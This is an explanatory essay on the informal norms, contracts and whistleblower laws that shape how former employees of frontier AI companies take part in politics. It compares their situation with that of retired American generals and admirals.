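# Conduct norms for former frontier AI developers in public politics

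## Who the former developers are and what counts as political activity

Conduct norms for former frontier AI developers are informal expectations about how people should behave in politics after leaving a company that builds the most capable AI systems. People from such companies testify before legislatures, sign open letters, fund campaigns and back candidates, and some may eventually want to hold office. Doctors and lawyers do all of this too, but a regulator can withdraw their licences. Former AI researchers hold no licence, so the norms depend on how colleagues, journalists, legislators and voters react, and these groups have only a few years of cases to go on.

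Calls for AI researchers to enter politics go back to at least 2018. Axios' *AI makers get political* reports that at a conference in Montreal that year, Ed Felten, a Princeton professor and former Obama adviser, told AI experts that they had "a duty to be more active" in public life. By then, employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon were signing petitions against defence and police contracts. Many researchers now take part in politics, and the dispute has moved from whether they should to what those who have left a developer should disclose, how firmly they should state things that outsiders cannot check, and whether money from AI shares belongs in an election.

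### The terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. Because that level changes as the technology advances, laws tend to set a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The looser definition works better for questions about people, because those questions depend on what someone saw and decided at work, and outsiders rarely know the size of a training run. It excludes the industry's suppliers and customers, such as Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that mostly builds on other companies' models.

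A former developer is anyone who has left a frontier AI developer, whatever their rank. A former leader is a former developer who was a founder, executive, board member or head of research. A researcher who criticises a safety decision usually did not make it, but a former leader may have made it or had a vote that could have stopped it. An audience can fairly ask former leaders about their part in such decisions.

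A developer counts as former only after leaving the company, not after changing posts within it. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, in a restructuring that Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked to model delays and several prominent departures. He does not count as a former developer because he stayed with the company (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*).

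A norm is an expectation about conduct that people follow partly because others expect it and react when someone breaks it. Norms have no law behind them, unlike contract terms and election rules, which a court can enforce. They also differ from habits, which don't depend on other people's expectations. If former researchers stayed out of election campaigns only because campaigns bored them, that would be a habit, and a researcher who joined a campaign would not be breaking a norm.

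A professional body admits people to an occupation, sets rules for them and can discipline or expel them, as a state bar does with American lawyers. Computing has learned societies, but developers don't have to belong to one to train a model.

### Four groups of people

Former developers fall roughly into four groups. The first is founders and executives who left, of whom Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous. He was a vice president at Google, in the research division that became part of Google DeepMind, when he resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Within weeks he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He fits this group more by title than by occupation, since he worked as a scientist.

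Former board members had power over the company without working in it day to day. Helen Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. In September 2024 she testified to a Senate subcommittee about how AI companies govern themselves.

Former researchers are the largest group in the public record. Alex Turner, an AI safety research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned publicly in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. He has also donated to a congressional candidate, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal election filings.

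Some people left one developer and now run another. Dario Amodei was one of seven OpenAI employees who left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and he is its chief executive. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. SpaceX, which he also runs, now owns xAI's models.

Amodei and Musk are former leaders of OpenAI by any reading of the definition, but the word "former" is misleading. People listen to a former insider partly because that person no longer has the employer's interests to protect, whereas Amodei and Musk each have a competing company's interests to protect. Their criticism of OpenAI may be right, but it also helps a rival, and any law they ask for will bind their own companies. Their inside knowledge of OpenAI is years old, though their knowledge of the industry is current because they still work in it. It seems most accurate to treat such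 a person as former with respect to the company they left and as a sitting executive with respect to AI policy.

The same difficulty arises with people below chief executive. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, announced in June 2026 that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*). Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI until 2024 and now works at Anthropic. Mission Local lists him among five Anthropic staff members who together gave $2.2 million to Public First, a political committee that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Someone reading the donation filing would see that he works at Anthropic but might not learn that he was also a leader at OpenAI.

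Few former leaders remain once we exclude those who run or work for a rival developer. The best-documented departures are those of researchers and other staff. *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, describes resignations over safety at OpenAI and a series of dismissals at Google after employees raised ethical or scientific objections.

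The wealthiest and most senior people have mostly acted politically while still in their jobs. Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $50 million to two political funding networks, was still OpenAI's president in October 2026, when Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) examined the gifts. Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", on the possible need to gain time for safety work, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. All of them held those jobs when they signed. There is therefore little evidence about how former leaders behave in politics, and much of what people believe about them is inferred from the behavior of lower-ranking researchers or of executives who never left.

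No chief executive of a frontier AI developer visibly left for politics between the start of October and late November 2026. The one departure that might look like a case, Jensen Huang's from Nvidia, does not count because Nvidia is a chip maker and he did not go into politics. He resigned as chief executive on 11 November, according to a regulatory filing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after President Trump had called for it, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

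### From testimony to public office

Political activity means public acts meant to affect elections, laws or official appointments. Court cases count if they settle what a law requires. Publishing a technical paper or explaining on a podcast how a model works does not count, but a resignation letter that ends by asking governments to step in probably does. The forms are listed here from least to most partisan, based on how directly each helps one party or candidate against another.

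Technical testimony comes first, because the witness answers lawmakers' questions and members of both parties can use the answers. Toner testified in 2024, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared at the same hearing. Open letters come next. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, the letter asked companies to avoid contract terms that silence criticism about risk, provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, support a culture that permits open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

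A court brief takes a side in a lawsuit. The usual form is the amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or argument. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed one in April 2025 in support of Musk's suit against the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The first-hand essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes another, which backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The essay's author persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign it, and Dean was working at Google when he signed.

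In an issue campaign, people spend months or years urging the public or officials to support a particular policy. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, organised a campaign in 2025 urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also joined public campaigns to influence policy.

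Donating is political activity aimed at elections. American law caps hard money, which goes directly to a candidate's campaign. It does not cap gifts to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Turner's gifts were hard money. By Mission Local's count, he gave at least half of the roughly $19,000 that four Google DeepMind people donated to Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress.

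An endorsement can cost nothing, and it commits the person more openly because it links their name to a candidate. Musk endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024.

Running for office is rarer. Will Hurd left OpenAI's board in 2023, the year he sought the Republican presidential nomination, but he had been a congressman before he joined the board. The candidates most associated with AI policy in 2026 did not come from frontier developers. Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee who ran for Congress in New York, wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that he had spent nearly a decade in the tech industry. Brad Carson is a former congressman who co-founded two AI policy organisations, and McHugh described him in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* as weighing a presidential run. No former employee of a frontier developer appears to have run for Congress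 in 2026, though a minor candidate could easily have gone unnoticed.

Public office can be technical or political. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, took a technical post in 2024 as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Musk held a political role for part of 2025, leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency.

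Christiano's case shows that the order is only approximate, since a technical government job is less partisan than a campaign donation. Testimony can be partisan if one party calls the witness to embarrass the other. Support for a bill can also become support for a person. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leadership opposed in 2024. Two years later he was running for Congress, with donations from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

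### Why anyone asks how they behave

Engineers from other industries go into politics without anyone proposing special norms for them. Former AI developers differ from these engineers in three ways, at least in degree.

Former developers know things that few others do. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls a technologist telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The figure is second-hand, and the essay acknowledges that the number has grown. But much of what matters for policy, such as how often a model misbehaves in testing or which warnings managers set aside, can be seen only from inside the companies. Turner gave this as part of his reason for donating, telling Mission Local that no law required companies to tell the federal government about certain security incidents. When a legislator has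 to choose between an insider's account and the company's denial, and can check neither, how the insider makes the claim matters more than usual.

Many of them also hold a great deal of stock. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth at $112 billion, which would make their combined fortune about $140 billion. The founders are still at Anthropic, but employees who leave a company may keep shares or rights to shares, known as retained equity, and its value can depend on the laws they campaign for or against. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because strict rules could lower the value of every developer, or they could hurt smaller rivals more and so raise the value of the largest. Unless listeners know that a former employee holds shares, they cannot tell whether that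 person is arguing for or against their own financial interest.

The third difference is public attention, which no longer depends on rank. Jacob Coxon was unknown until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Within days, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow. A junior researcher who expects a few hundred readers may get a reply from the president, and may not have considered beforehand what he owes such a large audience.

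### No licence, and no written code

People can work at a frontier AI developer without passing an exam or holding a licence, and nobody keeps a register of them. So no one knows how many former developers there are, and no institution can strike one off. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, argued in a 2022 interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the field lagged badly in developing professional norms of any kind.

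As of late November 2026, there appears to be no written code or pledge on how former developers should conduct themselves in politics, though a private understanding among a few dozen people who left the same company would leave little public trace.

Several documents resemble conduct norms for former developers in politics but cover something else. The AI Pledge for Humanity, with more than 1,000 signatories, commits them to sharing the gains from AI and supporting a universal basic income, but does not address political conduct. The AI Alliance's code of conduct sets standards for a harassment-free community. The "Right to Warn" letter concerns people who speak out, but the duties in it fall on companies. OpenAI's position on political giving, that staff may take part in a personal capacity and "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", covers current employees. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying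 and political donations by its planned public benefit fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), but its founders and former staff remain free to spend their own money.

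## Checking which contracts and laws still bind a person who has left

Someone who leaves a frontier AI company is still bound by some of the promises they made while working there. These may be in the employment agreement, a confidentiality agreement, the documents that granted shares, or any separation agreement. Some laws also limit what former employees can do, even if they signed nothing. A former developer who wants to act politically should review these contracts and laws before the first interview, ideally with an employment lawyer, because small differences in wording decide many of the questions. US law matters most, particularly California's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

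### Confidentiality and criticism

A confidentiality term forbids a person to reveal non-public information learned at work, such as test results, internal messages or plans for a model, and it usually outlasts the job. It cannot cover what the company has already published, or an opinion that reveals no inside information. It also cannot lawfully stop someone from answering a subpoena, and several laws let people report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities despite the term. A company that suspects a breach often starts by sending a lawyer's letter. It can then ask a court for damages and an order to stop. If the contract requires private arbitration, the company goes to an arbitrator instead, and the public may never hear of the dispute.

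A non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, is a bigger obstacle to political work than a confidentiality clause because it covers opinions and true statements that contain no secrets. A former researcher could argue for mandatory safety testing without naming a former employer, but a legislator would probably first ask whether that employer tests properly. California law stops such clauses from silencing staff about unlawful acts in the workplace, though much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The company can pursue a breach as it would a leak, unless its contracts provide a faster penalty.

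### Shares, and the OpenAI dispute of 2024

A company can sometimes penalize a former employee faster through equity than by suing. The documents that grant shares may allow the company to cancel them, or block their sale, if the former employee breaks another agreement. The former employee then has to sue to get the shares back or be allowed to sell them. A company cannot lawfully take shares in retaliation for a legally protected report, but few people would want to rely on that protection if it meant risking most of their savings.

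Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign the company's exit agreement or signed it and then broke its terms. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described it that month in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

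Five days later Vox, the news site that had carried the article, published documents showing how OpenAI applied the pressure. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their units, as OpenAI called its shares. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. One man declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then said he could keep his units but threatened to shut him out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. Units that nobody can sell are worth little, but the company could still truthfully claim that it had never taken anyone's equity.

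The sums were large because investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion at the time and staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement. This put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. By his own account, that was about 85% of his family's net worth. Piper first reported that he had surrendered the equity, but OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so it seems that he did not forfeit it. He remained under a confidentiality agreement, which shows that refusing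 to sign an exit agreement does not cancel a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI retreated within a week. The day after Piper's article, Altman apologised, writing that the company had never clawed back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then found that Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, and that these documents contained the clawback powers. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, but it makes the claim of ignorance harder to accept. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees who backed Musk's lawsuit in 2025, told the court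 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was then working at Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a company statement quoted in Quartz. A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the person who left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that OpenAI had released most former staff, but not all.

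Kokotajlo and twelve others followed on 4 June with the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four who were still employed there signed anonymously, which is some evidence that they still feared reprisal after the company's retreat. Besides non-disparagement terms, the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which they said let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They added that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they had in mind came mostly from conduct that broke no law.

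The signatories wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risk, but accepted that companies could guard trade secrets. They agreed to raise concerns first through an anonymous internal or official channel once an adequate one existed, and argued that employees should remain free to go to the public until then. William Saunders (2024), a signatory, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September. The clauses also prompted Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to write to Altman.

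### Exit terms in 2026

OpenAI's promises of May 2024 are still the clearest public statement of any leading developer's exit terms, but they did not fully cover share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, but this was not a commitment. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind and xAI appear to have made no comparable statement.

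None of these companies seems to publish its current exit papers in full, so a person leaving in 2026 cannot safely rely on what a colleague signed two years earlier. Former leaders need to take particular care because mutual clauses are the sort of term a departing executive negotiates. The people who know most about a company's decisions may therefore be the most likely to have stayed bound after 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether a former leader's silence about an old employer comes from loyalty, indifference or a contract.

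### Trade secrets and securities rules

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, training methods and the details of some tests would probably qualify. A fact does not qualify merely because managers find it embarrassing. The law forbids people to disclose trade secrets even if they never signed a confidentiality agreement. A US federal law of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection would not cover a television interview. The company can sue for damages, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate theft.

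Securities rules forbid people to trade on important information that other investors lack, or to pass it to someone who then trades. These rules began to matter more to Anthropic's former staff when the company listed its shares in November 2026. They do not forbid criticism of a listed company, but a person who sells shares the day before accusing the company of hiding a safety failure has a legal problem, even if the accusation is sincere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can seek fines, and prosecutors handle the most serious cases.

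Former staff can also take some concerns to the SEC. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations, and that the SEC may pay a reward for a report of securities fraud. A safety problem is within the SEC's remit only if it is also a problem for investors, for example if a company told them it runs a test that it had dropped.

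### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws limit what a company may do to someone who makes certain reports to certain recipients. The most specific one now in force for AI staff is California's SB 53, whose protections took effect in January 2026. One of the two kinds of report it protects is a report of a breach of SB 53 itself, which any employee may make, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Breaches include misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a serious incident within 15 days, and failure by a large developer to follow its own published safety framework.

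The other kind concerns dangers that break no law, and only "covered employees" may report these. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean a small safety team or a large part of the workforce, and the institute expects that courts may have to decide. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A risk of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents falls outside the definition.

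The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. It forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so a company that punishes one cannot use a confidentiality agreement as a defence. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

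The law also caps official penalties at only $10,000 per violation, although the employee can sue for more. It leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing. It refers to employees but does not mention people who have already left, so a former researcher who first reports a danger after resigning cannot be sure of protection. As of January 2026, the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, though that list has probably grown since.

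No federal whistleblower law yet covers AI staff specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would do so, and it expressly includes former employees and contractors. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's casualty threshold. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending in early November, according to the Legal 500 article. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

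Federal law could also displace California's. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, a draft package from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have replaced state frontier safety laws. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan was reworking one of the package's bills, the FRONTIER Act, to override only less stringent state laws, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who relies on SB 53 in 2027 should check that it is still in force.

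The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers former workers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect public statements when official channels have failed to act or the public interest is in imminent danger. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has its own law, which covers dangers to health and safety and voids contract terms that stop workers from making protected reports. It protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

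### Reporting to an authority and campaigning

Whether the American laws protect a disclosure depends on who receives it. The same facts may be protected in a letter to California's attorney general but not in a campaign speech. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Its phrase "federal authority" also may not include members of Congress. An older California law protects people who give evidence to a public body holding a hearing, but only if the evidence is about violations of the law. A former researcher who volunteers to testify about a danger that breaks no law therefore has less protection than they might expect at a formal hearing.

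Campaigning gets almost no protection. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, but a person who has left no longer has a job for that rule to protect, and the rule does not release anyone from a promise of confidentiality. Donations and candidacy raise no whistleblower question, and election law deals with them separately, for instance by limiting gifts to candidates.

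### One sentence on television

Suppose a researcher left a large developer in California this year and wants to say in a television interview that the company skipped a safety test before releasing a model. She still holds shares, and she signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement clause.

Confidentiality is her main problem. If the company has never disclosed the omission, she knows about it only from her job, and the agreement probably covers it. She should check whether the company's published safety reports or earlier press coverage show that the test is missing. If she signed a non-disparagement clause, the sentence would breach it even if every word were public, because it is criticism. Her share documents will show whether a breach of confidentiality lets the company cancel her equity or stop her from selling it.

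The fact that a test is missing is probably not a trade secret, but how the test works might be, so she should leave out the method and the scores. If the company's shares trade publicly, she should not sell any before the broadcast or tell a friend who might. She also has to be right, because a false statement of fact that harms a company can lead to a defamation suit. The word "skipped" is ambiguous if the company ran the test late or replaced it with another one.

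Whistleblower protection depends on who receives the disclosure. If the company's published framework promised the test, then skipping it may breach SB 53, and she can tell the attorney general, though it is unclear whether the law covers someone who has already left. She has no such protection if she discloses it on television. She could sensibly report first and then speak from the public record, saying that the framework promises a test, the company's published results do not include it, and the attorney general should ask why. That would be less compelling on television, and a lawyer should still review it. She could also give an opinion without inside detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in 2024 that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build human-level AI. His remark revealed no test result or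 plan, though a non-disparagement clause would have barred it.

### Taking a government post while still bound

Governments recruit former developers because they need people who know how models are built, as the US did when it hired Paul Christiano in 2024. A later recruit to an AI safety body may still be bound by a promise not to criticise a former employer, even though the job may require them to write that the company's tests are inadequate. A court might well refuse to enforce the promise against someone doing public work, but the official could have millions of dollars in shares at stake and may not want to risk losing them. If the promise must be kept secret, as in OpenAI's old agreement, the agency may not know to ask about it.

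An ordinary confidentiality agreement causes much less trouble than a non-disparagement clause, since an official can judge a company without publishing its secrets. The simplest remedy for a non-disparagement clause is a written release before the official takes office. OpenAI's 2024 memo showed that a company can release hundreds of people at once. If the company refuses, the official could stay out of decisions about it, but an AI regulator who cannot deal with one of the leading developers may not be much use. US ethics rules cover officials' shares in companies their work affects, but they do not seem to directly address a promise not to criticize a company.

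### What no contract or statute settles

A former developer can pass all these checks and still mislead people. American law does not generally require a guest on a news programme to disclose shares in the company under discussion, or to say that their inside knowledge is three years old. Nobody can sue over a sincere but very overconfident forecast. The law also doesn't settle when silence is wrong, so someone who knows of a serious but legal danger, and whose contract forbids mentioning it, has to decide for themselves whether to break the contract and accept the consequences.

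The "Right to Warn" signatories agreed to try other channels before going public and to release no more confidential information than necessary. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it has not specified when someone who used that channel without result may go to the press.

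## What retired officers, psychiatrists and atomic scientists have been expected to do

Contracts and statutes leave former AI developers to decide how partisan to be, how far to speak beyond what they have seen, and whether to act alone or with others. People in other occupations have faced the same decisions. Retired American generals and admirals have an unwritten norm against joining partisan contests, and psychiatrists have a written rule about public figures. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had neither, and organised a political movement within months of its first use.

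### Retired generals and admirals

Many people inside and outside the American military expect its generals and admirals to stay out of partisan politics even after they retire. Few dispute the norm for serving officers, because elected civilians command the armed forces and need to trust that officers will obey whichever party wins.

Very few of these expectations are law once an officer retires. Retired officers remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal code, which forbids officers to use contemptuous words about the president, but observers think prosecution of a retiree is very unlikely. Defense Department rules limit how retired officers who run for office may use their rank in advertisements, and they bar retired flag officers from lobbying their old service for one to two years. No such rule covers endorsements, according to *Speaking Out* (Brooks,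 Robinson and Urben, 2023), a Texas National Security Review study of retired flag officers.

People who favour restraint argue that retired generals still share responsibility for protecting the military's reputation. The historian Richard Kohn compared retired four-star officers to "princes of the church". Most Americans do not clearly distinguish retired from serving generals and admirals, and most assume that the retired ones express the views of those still in uniform. The scholar Jason Dempsey has written of a "paradox of prestige", in which politicians want officers' endorsements because the public trusts the military, but each endorsement may use up some of that trust. Critics object most to endorsements, because the officer uses rank and service to support a candidate without facing the voters. They say that officers who want to enter politics should run for office.

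Defenders of retired officers who speak out reply that they have the same right to free speech as other citizens and know things about war that voters need to hear. They add that the United States has elected generals since George Washington without losing civilian control. Some defenders accept the norm in ordinary times but think it can be broken when the stakes are high enough. That exception is hard to limit, because the person who wants to speak also decides whether the times are extraordinary.

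#### How the norm weakened

Retired officers began endorsing candidates regularly after 1992, when Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed Bill Clinton. Crowe wrote in his memoir that he partly wanted to dispel the idea that all officers were Republicans. But 85 retired flag officers endorsed George W. Bush in 2000, and 500 endorsed Mitt Romney in 2012. Zachary Griffiths and Olivia Simon found that endorsements since Crowe's had gone to Republican presidential candidates eight times more often than to Democrats.

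Brooks and colleagues point out that the change began before social media and the current level of polarisation. They suggest that officers had become more partisan, that many who had served in Vietnam distrusted civilian leaders, and that rising public confidence made officers more useful to campaigns. Among military leaders surveyed by the political scientist Ole Holsti, the share calling themselves Republican rose from 33% in 1976 to 67% in 1996. Colin Powell also set an example while still serving as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, when he published an article opposing Clinton's proposal for Bosnia on the eve of the 1992 election.

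In 2016 retired generals spoke at both parties' conventions, and Michael Flynn led the Republican delegates in chanting "lock her up" about Hillary Clinton. Former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs urged retired officers to stay out of partisan politics. Admiral Michael Mullen was among the most forceful, but in 2020, after the authorities cleared protesters from Lafayette Square in Washington, he questioned Donald Trump's leadership in an *Atlantic* article titled "I Cannot Remain Silent". Brooks and colleagues count this as a breach of his own advice.

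Only about 5% of living retired flag officers endorse candidates. In a 2009 survey, 68% of Army officers agreed that retired generals could properly express political views in public, but only 49% did in a similar survey conducted between 2017 and 2020. The norm against doing so may have gained support within the Army because breaches became so conspicuous. Brooks and colleagues class the norm as contested, meaning that officers accept it unevenly and only sometimes object when a peer breaches it.

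#### What retired officers say about it

Brooks and colleagues sent an anonymous online survey to 39 retired flag officers between December 2020 and January 2021 to learn how they saw the norm, and 23 completed it. The researchers asked what political activities respondents had taken part in, which ones made them uncomfortable and what pressure they had felt, and had them rate the importance of various considerations from 0 to 10. Nine of the 23 had been four-star officers. Eighteen had served in the Army, partly because two of the researchers, one a serving Army officer and the other retired, recruited through their own contacts. Thirteen called themselves independents, six Republicans and one a Democrat.

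Such a small group cannot represent the more than 7,500 retired flag officers, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They deliberately approached some officers who had been politically vocal. As a result, 32% of respondents had endorsed a candidate, compared with about 5% of all retired flag officers.

Most respondents agreed that officers follow an unspoken code on domestic politics, and that it should be looser for retirees than for serving officers. Endorsing a candidate made 71% uncomfortable, including, it seems, some who had done it. Speaking at a rally made 76% uncomfortable, and only 9% (about two people) had done it. Respondents were almost evenly split over donations and over publicly criticising a politician for politicising the military. Few objected to writing opinion articles or giving television interviews about foreign policy, and a majority had done both. One respondent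 described the default as staying out of "political discourse (not policy discourse)", though another complained that almost everything now has a political side.

Several thought the norm no longer applied to someone who ran for office, because a candidate has openly become a politician. Very few wanted to ban all political comment, and one of them still exempted candidates.

Respondents ranked democratic institutions, the Constitution and their own moral convictions as their top reasons for speaking. About two in five said recent events such as Lafayette Square had led them to speak, or nearly had. One said that silence would have been "a dereliction of duty". These retirees thus saw a reason to get involved in politics in the same oath that serving officers cite as a reason to stay out.

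The retired officers surveyed ranked pressure from their peers lowest among their reasons, which is hard to believe. About 69% said that other officers had urged them to endorse a candidate, and 46% that others had urged them not to. Griffiths and Simon had found that personal connections among retired officers explained most endorsements better than ideology or material gain. Brooks and colleagues suspect that respondents preferred to give loftier reasons.

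Nearly half of respondents said that fellow retired officers had mostly supported their choice to speak or stay silent, about a fifth reported mixed reactions, and nobody reported mostly criticism. Retired officers can choose their company, so those who endorse candidates may see less of peers who disapprove, which would weaken a norm enforced by peer disapproval.

#### Whether endorsements move voters or damage trust

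The evidence that officers change votes is modest. In a survey experiment during the 2012 presidential campaign, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver told some respondents that most members of the military and veterans supported one of the candidates. Support for Barack Obama rose among independents who were told the military favored him. Mitt Romney gained little from the same claim, perhaps because people already expected the military to prefer a Republican.

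The same researchers found clearer effects on a question closer to officers' expertise. In *Listening to the Generals* (2013), they reported that public support for using force abroad fell by about 7 percentage points when people learned that senior officers opposed it, and rose by about 3 points when the officers approved. An effect of that size could matter in a close debate, but the survey respondents had just read the officers' position, while real voters hear many competing messages.

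Brooks and colleagues describe research in which officers' political statements considerably reduced their own credibility and the military's. The size of the loss depended heavily on whether the listener shared the officer's party. Long-run polling doesn't show an obvious collapse in public confidence. Gallup found that an average of 58% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military in the 1980s and 66% in the early 1990s, and confidence was higher still during the wars after 2001, when endorsements were growing. Wars, patriotism and much else also affect confidence, so endorsements could still have eroded it slowly, but the polling suggests that endorsements on this scale did not quickly ruin the military's reputation.

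#### How far this fits AI

The main reason for the military norm does not apply to AI. Generals should not be partisan because they command the state's weapons on behalf of whoever wins an election. AI companies are private businesses that lobby, and their executives donate to political groups, so a former researcher who endorses a candidate is not breaking any promise of neutrality made by the company.

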